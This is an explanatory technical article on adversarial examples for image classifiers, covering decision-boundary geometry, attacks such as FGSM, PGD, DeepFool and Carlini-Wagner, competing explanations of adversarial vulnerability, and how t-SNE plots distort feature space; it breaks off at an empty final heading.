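# Adversarial examples and class boundaries in feature space

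## How a classifier draws boundaries and how an attack crosses them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The standard cases are photographs. A person sees the same cat before and after the change, but the model changes its label from "cat" to "dog" or a less similar class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They built such an image from every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

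Researchers usually explain adversarial examples geometrically. A classifier divides the possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and an attack moves an image across a border between them. Researchers often illustrate this with plots of a network's internal features made with t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours tend to stay near. Readers of such plots tend to come away with three distinct beliefs that are easy to confuse: that attacks succeed first on images near a border, that attacked images end up near a border, and that the wrong label is the one the model ranked second before the attack.

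### One cat, from pixels to label

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs, frogs and trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives a cat picture as a list of 3,072 numbers, which is one point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked a small CIFAR-10 network, which we use as an example. Its four convolutional layers slide small filters over the image, and two pooling steps shrink the result. Two more layers then turn it into 256 numbers, called the penultimate-layer features. They form the vector that the network computes just before its final linear layer, and feature space is the space of all such vectors. We call the cat's feature vector h.

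The final layer holds a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class k, and it computes one raw score per class, the logit:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Softmax then turns the ten logits into probabilities that add up to one, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose the cat picture gets a logit of 6 for cat, 4 for dog, 2 for frog and 0 for each of the other seven classes. Softmax gives cat about 85%, dog 12%, frog 1.6% and the rest 0.2% each, so the label is "cat". Dog is the runner-up class, meaning the wrong class with the highest probability on the clean input. The logit margin, the highest logit minus the second highest, is 2.

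### Flat boundaries and bent ones

A decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest-scoring classes tie. The cat and dog logits are equal where (w_cat − w_dog) · h + (b_cat − b_dog) = 0. This equation is linear in h, so its solutions would form a line in a two-dimensional feature space and form a hyperplane in a 256-dimensional one. Nine such hyperplanes, one for each other class, enclose the cat region. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) describe this kind of region as a convex polyhedron for a linear classifier, and note that the description fails when the classifier is non-linear.

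Seen from pixel space, the whole network is non-linear. The ties are the same ties, but each one is now a condition on 3,072 pixel values that pass through six layers before they reach the flat sheet, and the boundary bends accordingly. (In a network built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the bent surface consists of a great many flat facets joined at angles.)

The input-space margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The feature-space margin is the distance from h to the nearest boundary in feature space. The layers in between can stretch some directions and shrink others, and ordinary training does not make the two margins correspond. An image of a cat whose features lie close to the dog boundary may therefore need a larger pixel change to alter its predicted class than one whose features lie further away.

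*L2-nonexpansive* networks are designed never to enlarge the distance between two inputs. For one such network trained on handwritten digits, *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) reports a strong correlation between the gap separating the top two outputs and the size of the input change needed to flip the label. The design also guarantees that no change smaller than half the gap can flip the label. Ordinary classifiers, which appear in most plots, have no such guarantee.

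### Measuring a change

The attacked image is x′ = x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the perturbation. The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, regardless of how many pixels change. With colour values from 0 to 255, a common L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 allows every value to change by up to 8 levels.

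An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims at a chosen one. The choice affects how much the image must change. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 change of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong class, 0.33 for a wrong class picked at random and 0.51 for the hardest, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest figure slightly understates the change needed, because their network was only 80% accurate and an image it already gets wrong needs no change. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, a change of 0.17 is less than one level out of 255 for each. Changing every value by the full 8 levels allowed moves the image about ten times as far.

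### Four attacks, two families

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack algorithms, divides gradient-based attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks raise the model's error as much as they can while keeping the change to the input within a set size. Minimal-norm attacks search for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), described by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), is a fixed-budget attack. It uses the loss, the training penalty that is high when the right class gets a low probability. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, then moves each value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, all in a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). One can shrink ε afterwards until the attack barely works, but *Adversarial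 Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that this searches only one direction and may miss a smaller change in another.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies the same idea in many small steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the attack starts from a random point within the budget, takes a signed gradient step, moves the image back inside the budget if it has left, and repeats. It continues after the image crosses a class boundary, because the loss can still rise.

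DeepFool is a minimal-norm attack. It treats the network as linear around the current image, finds the nearest boundary of that simplified classifier, steps to it, and repeats from the new position until the label changes. Because this often stops exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final perturbation by 2% to push the image across. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, against 12% for FGSM with its perturbation size set so that 90% of images were misclassified.

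The Carlini-Wagner attack, also minimal-norm, minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays positive until the target class has the highest logit. A setting called κ (kappa) controls how far the target's logit should lead the next highest. At κ = 0 the penalty stops falling once the two logits are equal, while at κ = 20 it keeps falling until the target leads by 20.

The distinction between minimal-norm and fixed-budget attacks is loose. A Carlini-Wagner attack with a high κ pushes an image well beyond the boundary, and Cinà and colleagues turn fixed-budget attacks into good minimal-norm ones by searching for the smallest budget at which they succeed. How far past the boundary an image ends up depends more on the attack's stopping rule than on its name.

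Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that an attack's success rate, the share of images it flips within a budget, is highly sensitive to the budget chosen. They also report that one attack's score for finding small changes was 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, where 100% means matching the best result of all the attacks tested. An attack may therefore fail to flip an image only because it is poorly implemented.

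### Training against attacks, and attacks that travel

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples to make it resist them. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM images into the training of a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and cut its error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues described the general method as a minimum over a maximum. For each image, training finds the change within the budget that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with the 8-level budget, classified 87.3% of images correctly when they were clean and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Later methods have raised the accuracy under attack. Adversarial training moves the boundaries, so findings about ordinary networks may not apply to networks trained this way.

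An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one used to make it. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between small MNIST networks. Images built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, and the rate in the opposite direction was 6.6%. Larger random noise fooled neither network. The attack uses the first model's boundaries to choose how to change the image, so the image fools the second model only if the change also carries it across one of that model's boundaries.

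A confusion matrix is a table that shows which labels a classifier gives to images of each class, with a row for each true class and a column for each label given. Researchers count the labels on unchanged images to make the clean confusion matrix, and the labels on attacked images to make the adversarial one. For CIFAR-10 the table is ten by ten and easy to read. ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, has 1,000 classes. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) count 130 of these as canines in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, so a wrong label can be a similar breed.

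### Three claims

**Clean points near a boundary are the easiest to attack.** If "near" refers to distance in input space, this is true almost by definition, because that distance is the size of the smallest change that works. The claim is informative only if "near" refers to features, logits or some other quantity that can be measured before the attack. Even if it holds, it describes only where points start. When untargeted PGD is run on cat images, those near the boundary are misclassified first as the budget grows. With a generous budget, however, the attack keeps raising the loss after they cross, so they may finish deep inside another region. That region need not belong to the runner-up class, since the attack only has to make "cat" unlikely. In a similar result with FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87% of the attacked images and gave its wrong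 labels an average probability of 96.6%, far higher than expected near a boundary, where the top two classes are about equally likely.

**Attacked images lie near a class boundary.** In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) infer this from the small size of modern perturbations, and use it to recover the right label by attacking the image a second time. They make an exception for some black-box attacks, which work without the network's gradients and can leave an image far from the boundary. For DeepFool, the claim is true almost by construction. But if an attack stops just past the point where two classes tie, with no limit on the size of the change, a cat image that is easy to attack and one that is hard to attack end up in much the same place, which could be beside the boundary between cat and frog. Their final positions don't show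 which one was harder to attack.

**An attack moves an image into the class the clean model was most likely to confuse with the right one.** For a single image, that is the class the model ranks second. For a whole class, it is the largest wrong entry in that class's row of the clean confusion matrix. The two can differ. Most misclassified cats may be labeled as dogs, for example, while the model ranks frog second for a particular cat. Ozbulak and colleagues found that 71% of the ImageNet adversarial examples that transferred landed in one of the top five classes for the clean image. This is suggestive, but the top five can include four wrong classes, and the claim is about only one of them.

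An attacker can ensure that every successful attack produces the runner-up label by aiming a Carlini-Wagner attack at each image's runner-up class. Setting κ to 20 pushes the attacked images well past the point where the two classes' logits are equal, and putting no limit on the size of the change lets the attack succeed on cat images whether they started near the boundary or far from it. An untargeted attack may produce a different label, even when it makes the smallest possible change, because the distance to a flat boundary depends on the two classes' weights as well as on the gap between their logits. For a cat image, dog can be the second most probable class while the frog boundary is closer.

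## Why boundaries lie close and which one an attack crosses first

A network can classify photographs accurately and still have a class boundary very close to almost every one of them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but none when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Researchers have proposed several geometric explanations for why the boundaries lie so close to the data. Most of these don't explain which class lies on the other side, which depends partly on the weights of the final layer.

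### Small changes that add up

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial examples to simple addition. Take a score that is linear in the pixel values, s = w · x. A perturbation δ adds w · δ to it. If no value may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The rise is then

w · δ = ε Σ |w| = ε m n

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The change to any single value can stay too small to notice while the effect on the score grows with n.

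For a CIFAR-10 image n is 3,072, and 8 levels out of 255 make ε about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every weight has size 0.01, each colour value adds only 0.0003 to the score, but together they add 0.96. Give each change a random sign instead and the contributions mostly cancel. Their average is zero and their typical size is ε m √n, or about 0.017. The aligned change moves the score √3,072 times as far, which is about 55. (The factor is smaller when the weights differ in size, about 44 if they follow a bell curve centred on zero.)

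This explains why random noise of the same size rarely fools a classifier, and why training on such noise is a poor defense. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random changes of ±ε to each pixel, and FGSM still fooled it 86.2% of the time.

If the argument is right, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on one MNIST image by moving it further along the FGSM direction. The logits followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range. Different models should also make similar mistakes, because they learn similar weights from similar data. When a deep network and a simple softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example generated using the deep network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6%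 of the time.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that the original score w · x grows with the input dimension n, as the perturbation's effect does, so the effect relative to the score stays constant. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each set. Making 99% of test images fail took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. They also built two artificial classes that a linear classifier separates without any adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier ignores the noise, so an attacker has to make the black half visibly paler to change its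 answer.

Their objection doesn't affect the factor of 55, because that compares two perturbations of the same image, but it does undermine the idea that more pixels make any linear classifier easier to fool. Deep networks may behave differently. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size. They needed steadily less distortion as resolution rose. They don't settle whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

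Another objection is that a ReLU network is linear only within each of many small pieces of pixel space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different pieces, and that the FGSM direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. The paper treats this as refuting the linear argument, but it rules out only the strict version, in which both images share one piece. The slopes of neighbouring pieces can be similar, and then the score still climbs almost steadily, as it did in the MNIST test.

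### Boundaries that lean towards the data

Tanay and Griffin argue that boundaries lie close to images because photographs vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt in a direction of low variation while changing the labels of few real images, and as it tilts it gets closer to all of them.

Suppose the centres of two classes lie one unit either side of an upright boundary, and the images do not vary in some second direction. If the boundary tilts by an angle θ towards that direction, every image keeps its label, but the distance from each centre to the boundary shrinks from 1 to cos θ, which is 0.16 at 81 degrees. The result is nearly the same if the images vary slightly in the second direction. Tanay and Griffin calculated that when normally distributed data has a millionth as much variance in the second direction as in the first, increasing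 the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of images.

One proposed explanation for the boundary's tilt is overfitting. If so, regularisation (a penalty on large weights) should reduce the tilt, and for linear classifiers it does. In an experiment on images of 3s and 7s, the angle between the trained boundary and the one halfway between the average 3 and the average 7 was about 4 degrees under strong regularisation and 83 degrees under weak regularisation. The weakly regularised classifier also did worse on new images.

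Some later work is consistent with this explanation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that input-space margins generally do not predict how well a network classifies new images, but that margins along directions of high variance do. This result is expected if boundaries can move closer to the images along the other directions with little loss of accuracy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt.

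However, the mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin offer the extension to deep networks as a hypothesis. Overfitting also does not easily explain why different models make the same errors. Goodfellow and colleagues had already asked in 2014 why networks would pick the same wrong class if each overfits in its own way. Networks trained on similar data share its directions of low variance, which may be part of the answer, but this does not explain why their boundaries would lean the same way.

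### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, also picture natural images as lying on a thin sheet, or manifold, in pixel space. In their account, training first pulls the boundary close to the whole sheet, then bends it into shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. An attacker can therefore cross the boundary by pushing an image a short way off the sheet. The perturbation looks like noise because it points away from all natural images, including those of the target class.

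The model also offers an explanation for a 2019 experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial images with their wrong labels. The network still classified many ordinary images correctly. In this model, an attack moves a cat image from just above the boundary to just below it, and the experimenters label it "dog". A second network that learns to keep such images below its boundary ends up with roughly the same boundary as the first.

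To test the model on a real network, Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary during training. As they had predicted, the distance dropped in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. They also estimated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, and ran PGD attacks along the sheet and away from it. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change needed was 0.30 for an unrestricted attack, 0.305 for attacks away from the sheet, and 1.87 for attacks along it.

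Much of that sixfold gap follows from the number of dimensions, so it is weaker support than it appears. The estimated sheet had 128 dimensions out of 3,072. For a linear score, confining an attack to 128 randomly chosen directions would increase the distance by a factor of about √(3,072/128), or 4.9. On MNIST and ImageNet, the measured increases were 3.6 and 5.7, both smaller than the 7 and 6.5 that random directions would give. Shamir and colleagues' own comparison with random vectors gave a similar result. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the perturbations avoided the sheet more than a random vector would.

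The off-sheet idea has some theoretical support. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proved that two-layer ReLU networks become more vulnerable to off-sheet changes as the gap between the dimension of pixel space and that of the data widens, though the networks' accuracy on ordinary data does not suffer.

Experimental results conflict on how much this matters in practice. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks that stay approximately on the sheet succeed more often than attacks that leave it. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) notes that defences built on the off-sheet idea have a poor record, but also describes an earlier experiment with a known image generator in which most adversarial examples did leave the sheet. The results may conflict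 partly because the sheet is hard to locate for real photographs. Shamir and colleagues list transfer between different networks as the main open problem for their model.

### Crowding in high dimensions

The last account needs no assumptions about training. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies inside or very close to any region that fills at least half the space. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate a bound that Shafahi and colleagues proved for points in a cube with sides of length 1. An image of a given class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

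1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, and the classifier must assign less than half the cube to that class. If the images were spread evenly, U would be 1, and the bound would cover at least 99.3% of them at a distance of 1. That distance is very short compared with the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube, which is 55 units long.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that each class of real images fills an exponentially smaller share of the cube as resolution rises. U therefore also grows exponentially, and the bound can drop below zero, where it guarantees nothing.

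Tests on real datasets also count against this explanation. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that concentration was not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) estimated from the distribution of CIFAR-10 images that an imperfect classifier could in principle be more than 93% robust to changes of up to 8 levels. One of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined in 2026 reached 71%. The estimate does not show how to train a better classifier, but it suggests that the data alone do not make such fragility unavoidable.

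Salvatore and colleagues studied the regions that networks assign to each class. They started from random noise, changed it until a network gave one class a probability above 90%, and repeated this many times. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, natural images of one class vary in about 10. They argue that a region extending in nearly every direction passes close to every image. They predicted that networks with lower-dimensional regions would resist attacks better, and this held across 18 networks. Even the most robust had regions of about 250 dimensions.

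The correlation does not show what causes what. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions. If a small change is enough to make the model confidently classify noise as a cat, the altered images keep nearly all of that variation, so a high count partly reflects how easy the region was to reach.

If every class has a region close to every image, the attacker's choice of wrong class should matter little. Consistent with this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks need only slightly more distortion than untargeted ones, and that the gap narrows as resolution rises. The choice can still matter a good deal for images as small as CIFAR-10's. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the hardest class to target required three times as much change to the image as the easiest.

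### The distance to each boundary

In feature space the boundaries are flat, so one can calculate which is nearest. Let i be the predicted class and j any other. A change η to the feature vector h makes their logits equal when

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · η = −(zᵢ − zⱼ)

For a given length of η, the gap closes fastest when η points straight along wⱼ − wᵢ. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length

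dᵢⱼ = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The feature-space margin is the smallest of these distances. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give the same formula and credit it to DeepFool, among others. They also note that if ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is the same for every pair of classes, the feature-space margin is the logit margin divided by that constant, and the runner-up class always has the nearest boundary.

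A classifier with three classes might give a picture logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for frog. If the cat weights differ from the dog weights and from the frog weights by vectors of length 1, the dog boundary is 2 units away and the frog boundary is 5. If the cat-frog difference instead has length 4, the frog boundary is only 5/4 = 1.25 units away, because each unit moved straight towards it closes the logit gap by 4, compared with 1 for the dog boundary. Frog is then the nearest class, although softmax gives it a probability of only 0.6%, against 11.8% for dog.

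DeepFool applies the same idea to pixels. Near the image x, each logit behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are its gradient, so the estimated distance is

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓzⱼ‖

For a linear classifier, the distance from an input x to the boundary between two classes is exactly the gap between their scores divided by the L2 norm of the difference between their gradients. For a deep network, this formula holds only near x, so DeepFool recalculates it after each step. If the attacker limits the largest change to any pixel instead of the L2 norm of the perturbation, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute gradient differences. Many small differences across pixels can make that sum large and so put the boundary close to x, which is the same reasoning as the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

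### Which way the loss pushes

FGSM and PGD do not calculate these distances. They usually follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is −log pᵢ when i is the right class. Written in terms of logits, the loss is

L = −zᵢ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Its derivative is pᵢ − 1 with respect to the right class's logit and pⱼ with respect to each wrong one. Each logit zₖ changes with the features at the rate wₖ, so

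∇ₕL = (pᵢ − 1)wᵢ + Σ pⱼwⱼ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The probabilities add up to one, so 1 − pᵢ equals the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. Substituting this gives

∇ₕL = Σ pⱼ(wⱼ − wᵢ)

Each wrong class pulls the features along the shortest route to its own boundary, with strength pⱼ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖. In the example, dog is e³, or about 20, times as probable as frog, so it pulls about 20 times as hard if the weight differences are equal. If the differences are 1 for dog and 4 for frog, dog still pulls about 5 times as hard, even though the frog boundary is closer.

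The two kinds of attack can therefore lead to different classes. Suppose the dog and frog weight differences are at right angles, and an attacker changes the features directly. A minimal-norm attack crosses into frog after 1.25 units. An attack that follows the gradient in very small steps moves toward dog and crosses that boundary 2.02 units from its starting point. Along the way, dog's probability rises, going from 20 times frog's to 46 times. If the attacker may move the features by at most 1.5 units, the gradient attack gets stuck before the dog boundary and fails, even though the frog boundary is within the limit.

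FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, which can again change which boundary the attack crosses first. If dog and frog each depend on one feature of their own, an FGSM step moves both features by the same amount, even when their gradients differ in size, and crosses the frog boundary first.

### Are untargeted attacks really targeted?

Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, use a similar gradient to argue that they are. Their Lemma 1 gives the feature part of the gradient as Σ pⱼwⱼ, without the −wᵢ. They derive the complete expression in their appendix, including (pᵢ − 1)wᵢ, but then remove that term, reasoning that a model with perfect labels has pᵢ = 1. If pᵢ were 1, every other probability would be 0 and the whole gradient would vanish. But a model can label an image correctly with pᵢ below 1, since it only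 has to rank the right class first. In the example, cat has a probability of 0.876, so the omitted term has a coefficient of −0.124, as large in magnitude as those of dog and frog combined.

The omission can change the direction. Adding the same vector to all three classes' weights shifts every logit by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The true gradient also stays the same, because it depends only on differences between weights, but the expression in Lemma 1 changes.

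Their main point still partly holds after the correction. The runner-up class still gets the largest coefficient, and when it is well ahead of the other wrong classes, it usually dominates the first step. Hou and colleagues support their inference from coefficients to directions by measuring the lengths of the weight vectors in three ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. In the smallest network, a ResNet-18, the lengths ranged only from 1.08 to 1.13. But the distances and the pulls depend on the differences between weight vectors, which can vary even when the lengths are equal, because the vectors can point in similar or opposite directions.

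Weight vectors of equal length limit how far the order of the classes can change. In the example, frog becomes the nearest class only if its weight difference from cat is more than 2.5 times as long as dog's. If all weight vectors are about 1.1 long, the cat and dog vectors would have to be within 47 degrees of each other, even if the frog vector pointed directly away from the cat vector. That could happen with two similar classes. To pull as hard as dog, frog would need a weight difference 20 times as long as dog's, which is much less likely.

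The argument mostly fails when the second and third logits are close. With logits of 6, 4 and 3.9, dog contributes only about 1.1 times as much to the gradient as frog if the weight differences are equal, and a small difference in weights is enough to reverse the order. A cross-entropy attack can fairly be called "in effect targeted" when the image has one clear runner-up, but this doesn't mean that every untargeted attack behaves this way. Hou and colleagues' network labelled a high share of attacked dogs as cats, but that share cannot show what happened to each image.

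### From features back to pixels

All of this assumes that an attacker can move the features equally easily in every direction. In practice the attacker changes pixels, and the network turns each pixel change into a feature change. For small changes the matrix J describes this step: a pixel change δ moves the features by Jδ. The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels is then Jᵀwₖ, and DeepFool's distance becomes

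(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖Jᵀ(wᵢ − wⱼ)‖

J can stretch some directions far more than others. In the earlier case where both weight differences have length 1, dog is 2 units away in feature space and frog is 5. Suppose one unit of pixel change can close the dog gap by 10 but the frog gap by 50. Frog is then closer in pixel space, at a distance of 0.1 compared with 0.2 for dog. The gradient also passes through J, which reduces dog's pull from 20 times frog's to 4 times.

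The order of two images by distance to a boundary can also reverse between feature space and pixel space. Suppose one cat image has a feature-space margin of 1, in a direction where one unit of pixel change moves its features by 2. It needs a pixel change of 0.5 to cross the boundary. Another has a margin of 2, in a direction where one unit of pixel change moves its features by 20, so it needs only 0.1. On a plot of feature space, the first image would look easier to attack.

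Tanay and Griffin produced an extreme case with a linear feature map. They whitened MNIST images, which rescaled the data to vary equally in every direction, including directions with almost no variation in the original images. They then trained a linear classifier on the result. It misclassified only 1.5% of test images, yet a pixel change of around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to flip a label. Rounding errors made the problem worse by leaving traces of variation in directions that should have had none, and the classifier relied heavily on those traces.

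Feature-space distances also have no fixed unit. Multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing the final weights by 10 leaves the logits unchanged for every image but makes all feature-space margins ten times larger. Goodfellow and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried adversarial training on hidden layers. In networks with unbounded activations, the activations became very large during training, so perturbations of a fixed size had little effect.

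Limiting how much a network can stretch distances, as L2-nonexpansive networks do, ensures that a large feature-space margin means a large input-space margin. A small feature-space margin can still correspond to a large input-space margin, because the network may have compressed the distance. Ngnawé and colleagues likewise point out that this limit does not ensure that the image with the smaller logit margin is easier to attack. In most of the adversarially trained networks they tested, however, ranking images by logit margin and by ease of attack gave largely the same order.

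## How t-SNE draws features and what it distorts

Most readers see feature space as a coloured scatter plot made with t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). The method takes a list of vectors, such as the 256 penultimate-layer features of each CIFAR-10 test image, and assigns each vector a pair of coordinates.

### From distances to neighbour probabilities

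The algorithm first turns distances into probabilities. For each image i, it centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) on the feature vector hᵢ and gives every other image j a probability based on the height of the curve at hⱼ:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all images except i. If a cat image has just three others around it, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σ is 1, their probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1.5%.

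The width σᵢ differs from image to image. The user sets a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each image should have, and the algorithm searches for the width that produces it. Perplexity is defined as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. In the example it is 1.7, since the cat has one close neighbour and a second, more distant one. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values.

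t-SNE uses a wider Gaussian for an image in a sparse region than for one in a dense region, so differences in density largely disappear from the plot. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two appeared about the same size.

Finally, t-SNE averages the two directions, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of images. Each image's own probabilities sum to one however far away its neighbours are, so even a remote image has a total of at least 1/2n and affects the layout.

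### From probabilities to a plane

t-SNE next looks for positions yᵢ on the plane that have similar probabilities. There it replaces the Gaussian with a Student-t curve, which falls off much more slowly:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

t-SNE converts distances in the plot to similarities with a Student t curve, which falls off more slowly than a Gaussian, to deal with what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be equally far apart, but in a plane only three can. A plane also has too little area for all the points at a moderate distance, and the slower curve lets them sit further out.

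t-SNE stretches the gaps between points because it weights distances with a Gaussian in feature space and a Student-t curve in the plot. With σ at 1, the Gaussian weight for a pair of points one unit apart is about 55 times the weight for a pair three units apart. If the plot places the nearer pair one unit apart, it has to place the other pair 10.4 units apart to get the same ratio from the Student-t curve.

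The algorithm measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ). The penalty is large when near neighbours end up far apart, and small when distant images end up side by side. Gradient descent then moves the points to reduce it. The gradient for point i is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

Each pair of points behaves as if joined by a spring, which pulls them together when they are too far apart for their probability and pushes them apart when they are too close.

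The user has to choose starting positions for the points, and different choices can produce different plots because the KL divergence has many local minima. Van der Maaten and Hinton used random positions close to the origin and ran 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps they multiplied every pᵢⱼ by 4, which tightens clusters and opens empty space between them. This is called early exaggeration.

### A plot without boundaries

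None of these steps uses the final layer's weights wₖ or constants bₖ, and the class labels only colour the points, so t-SNE draws no decision boundary. If we add 2 to the constant for dog, the cat image with a logit of 6 for cat and 4 for dog moves onto the cat-dog boundary, and some other cat images are now classified as dogs. The feature vectors haven't changed, so every point on the t-SNE plot stays where it was.

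The plot also reflects differences that don't affect the label. The probabilities of ten classes depend only on the differences between ten weight vectors, and those differences span at most nine of the feature space's 256 dimensions. An image can move any distance in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 247, without changing any probability. But moving changes its distances to other images, which may change its place on the plot.

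In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) found that t-SNE often places remote outliers at the edges of clusters. A point at the edge of a cluster may therefore be an outlier that is nowhere near a class boundary.

The points at the edge of a t-SNE cluster are sometimes the ambiguous ones. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, plotted two overlapping Gaussian clusters and found that t-SNE pushed the points from the overlap to the cluster edges and drew the clusters tighter than they were. The plot was more misleading on real data. When they applied t-SNE to CIFAR-10 features from a ResNet-18, some images that the network was unsure about appeared in well-separated clusters, where they looked like clear cases.

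Liu and colleagues traced this to jumps in the mapping. They held a finished plot fixed, added one point, and moved it gradually in the original space from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other. Its best position on the plot jumped instead of moving gradually. A small change to an image's features can therefore move its point across a wide gap on the plot, which makes the change look large.

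### One plot, many datasets

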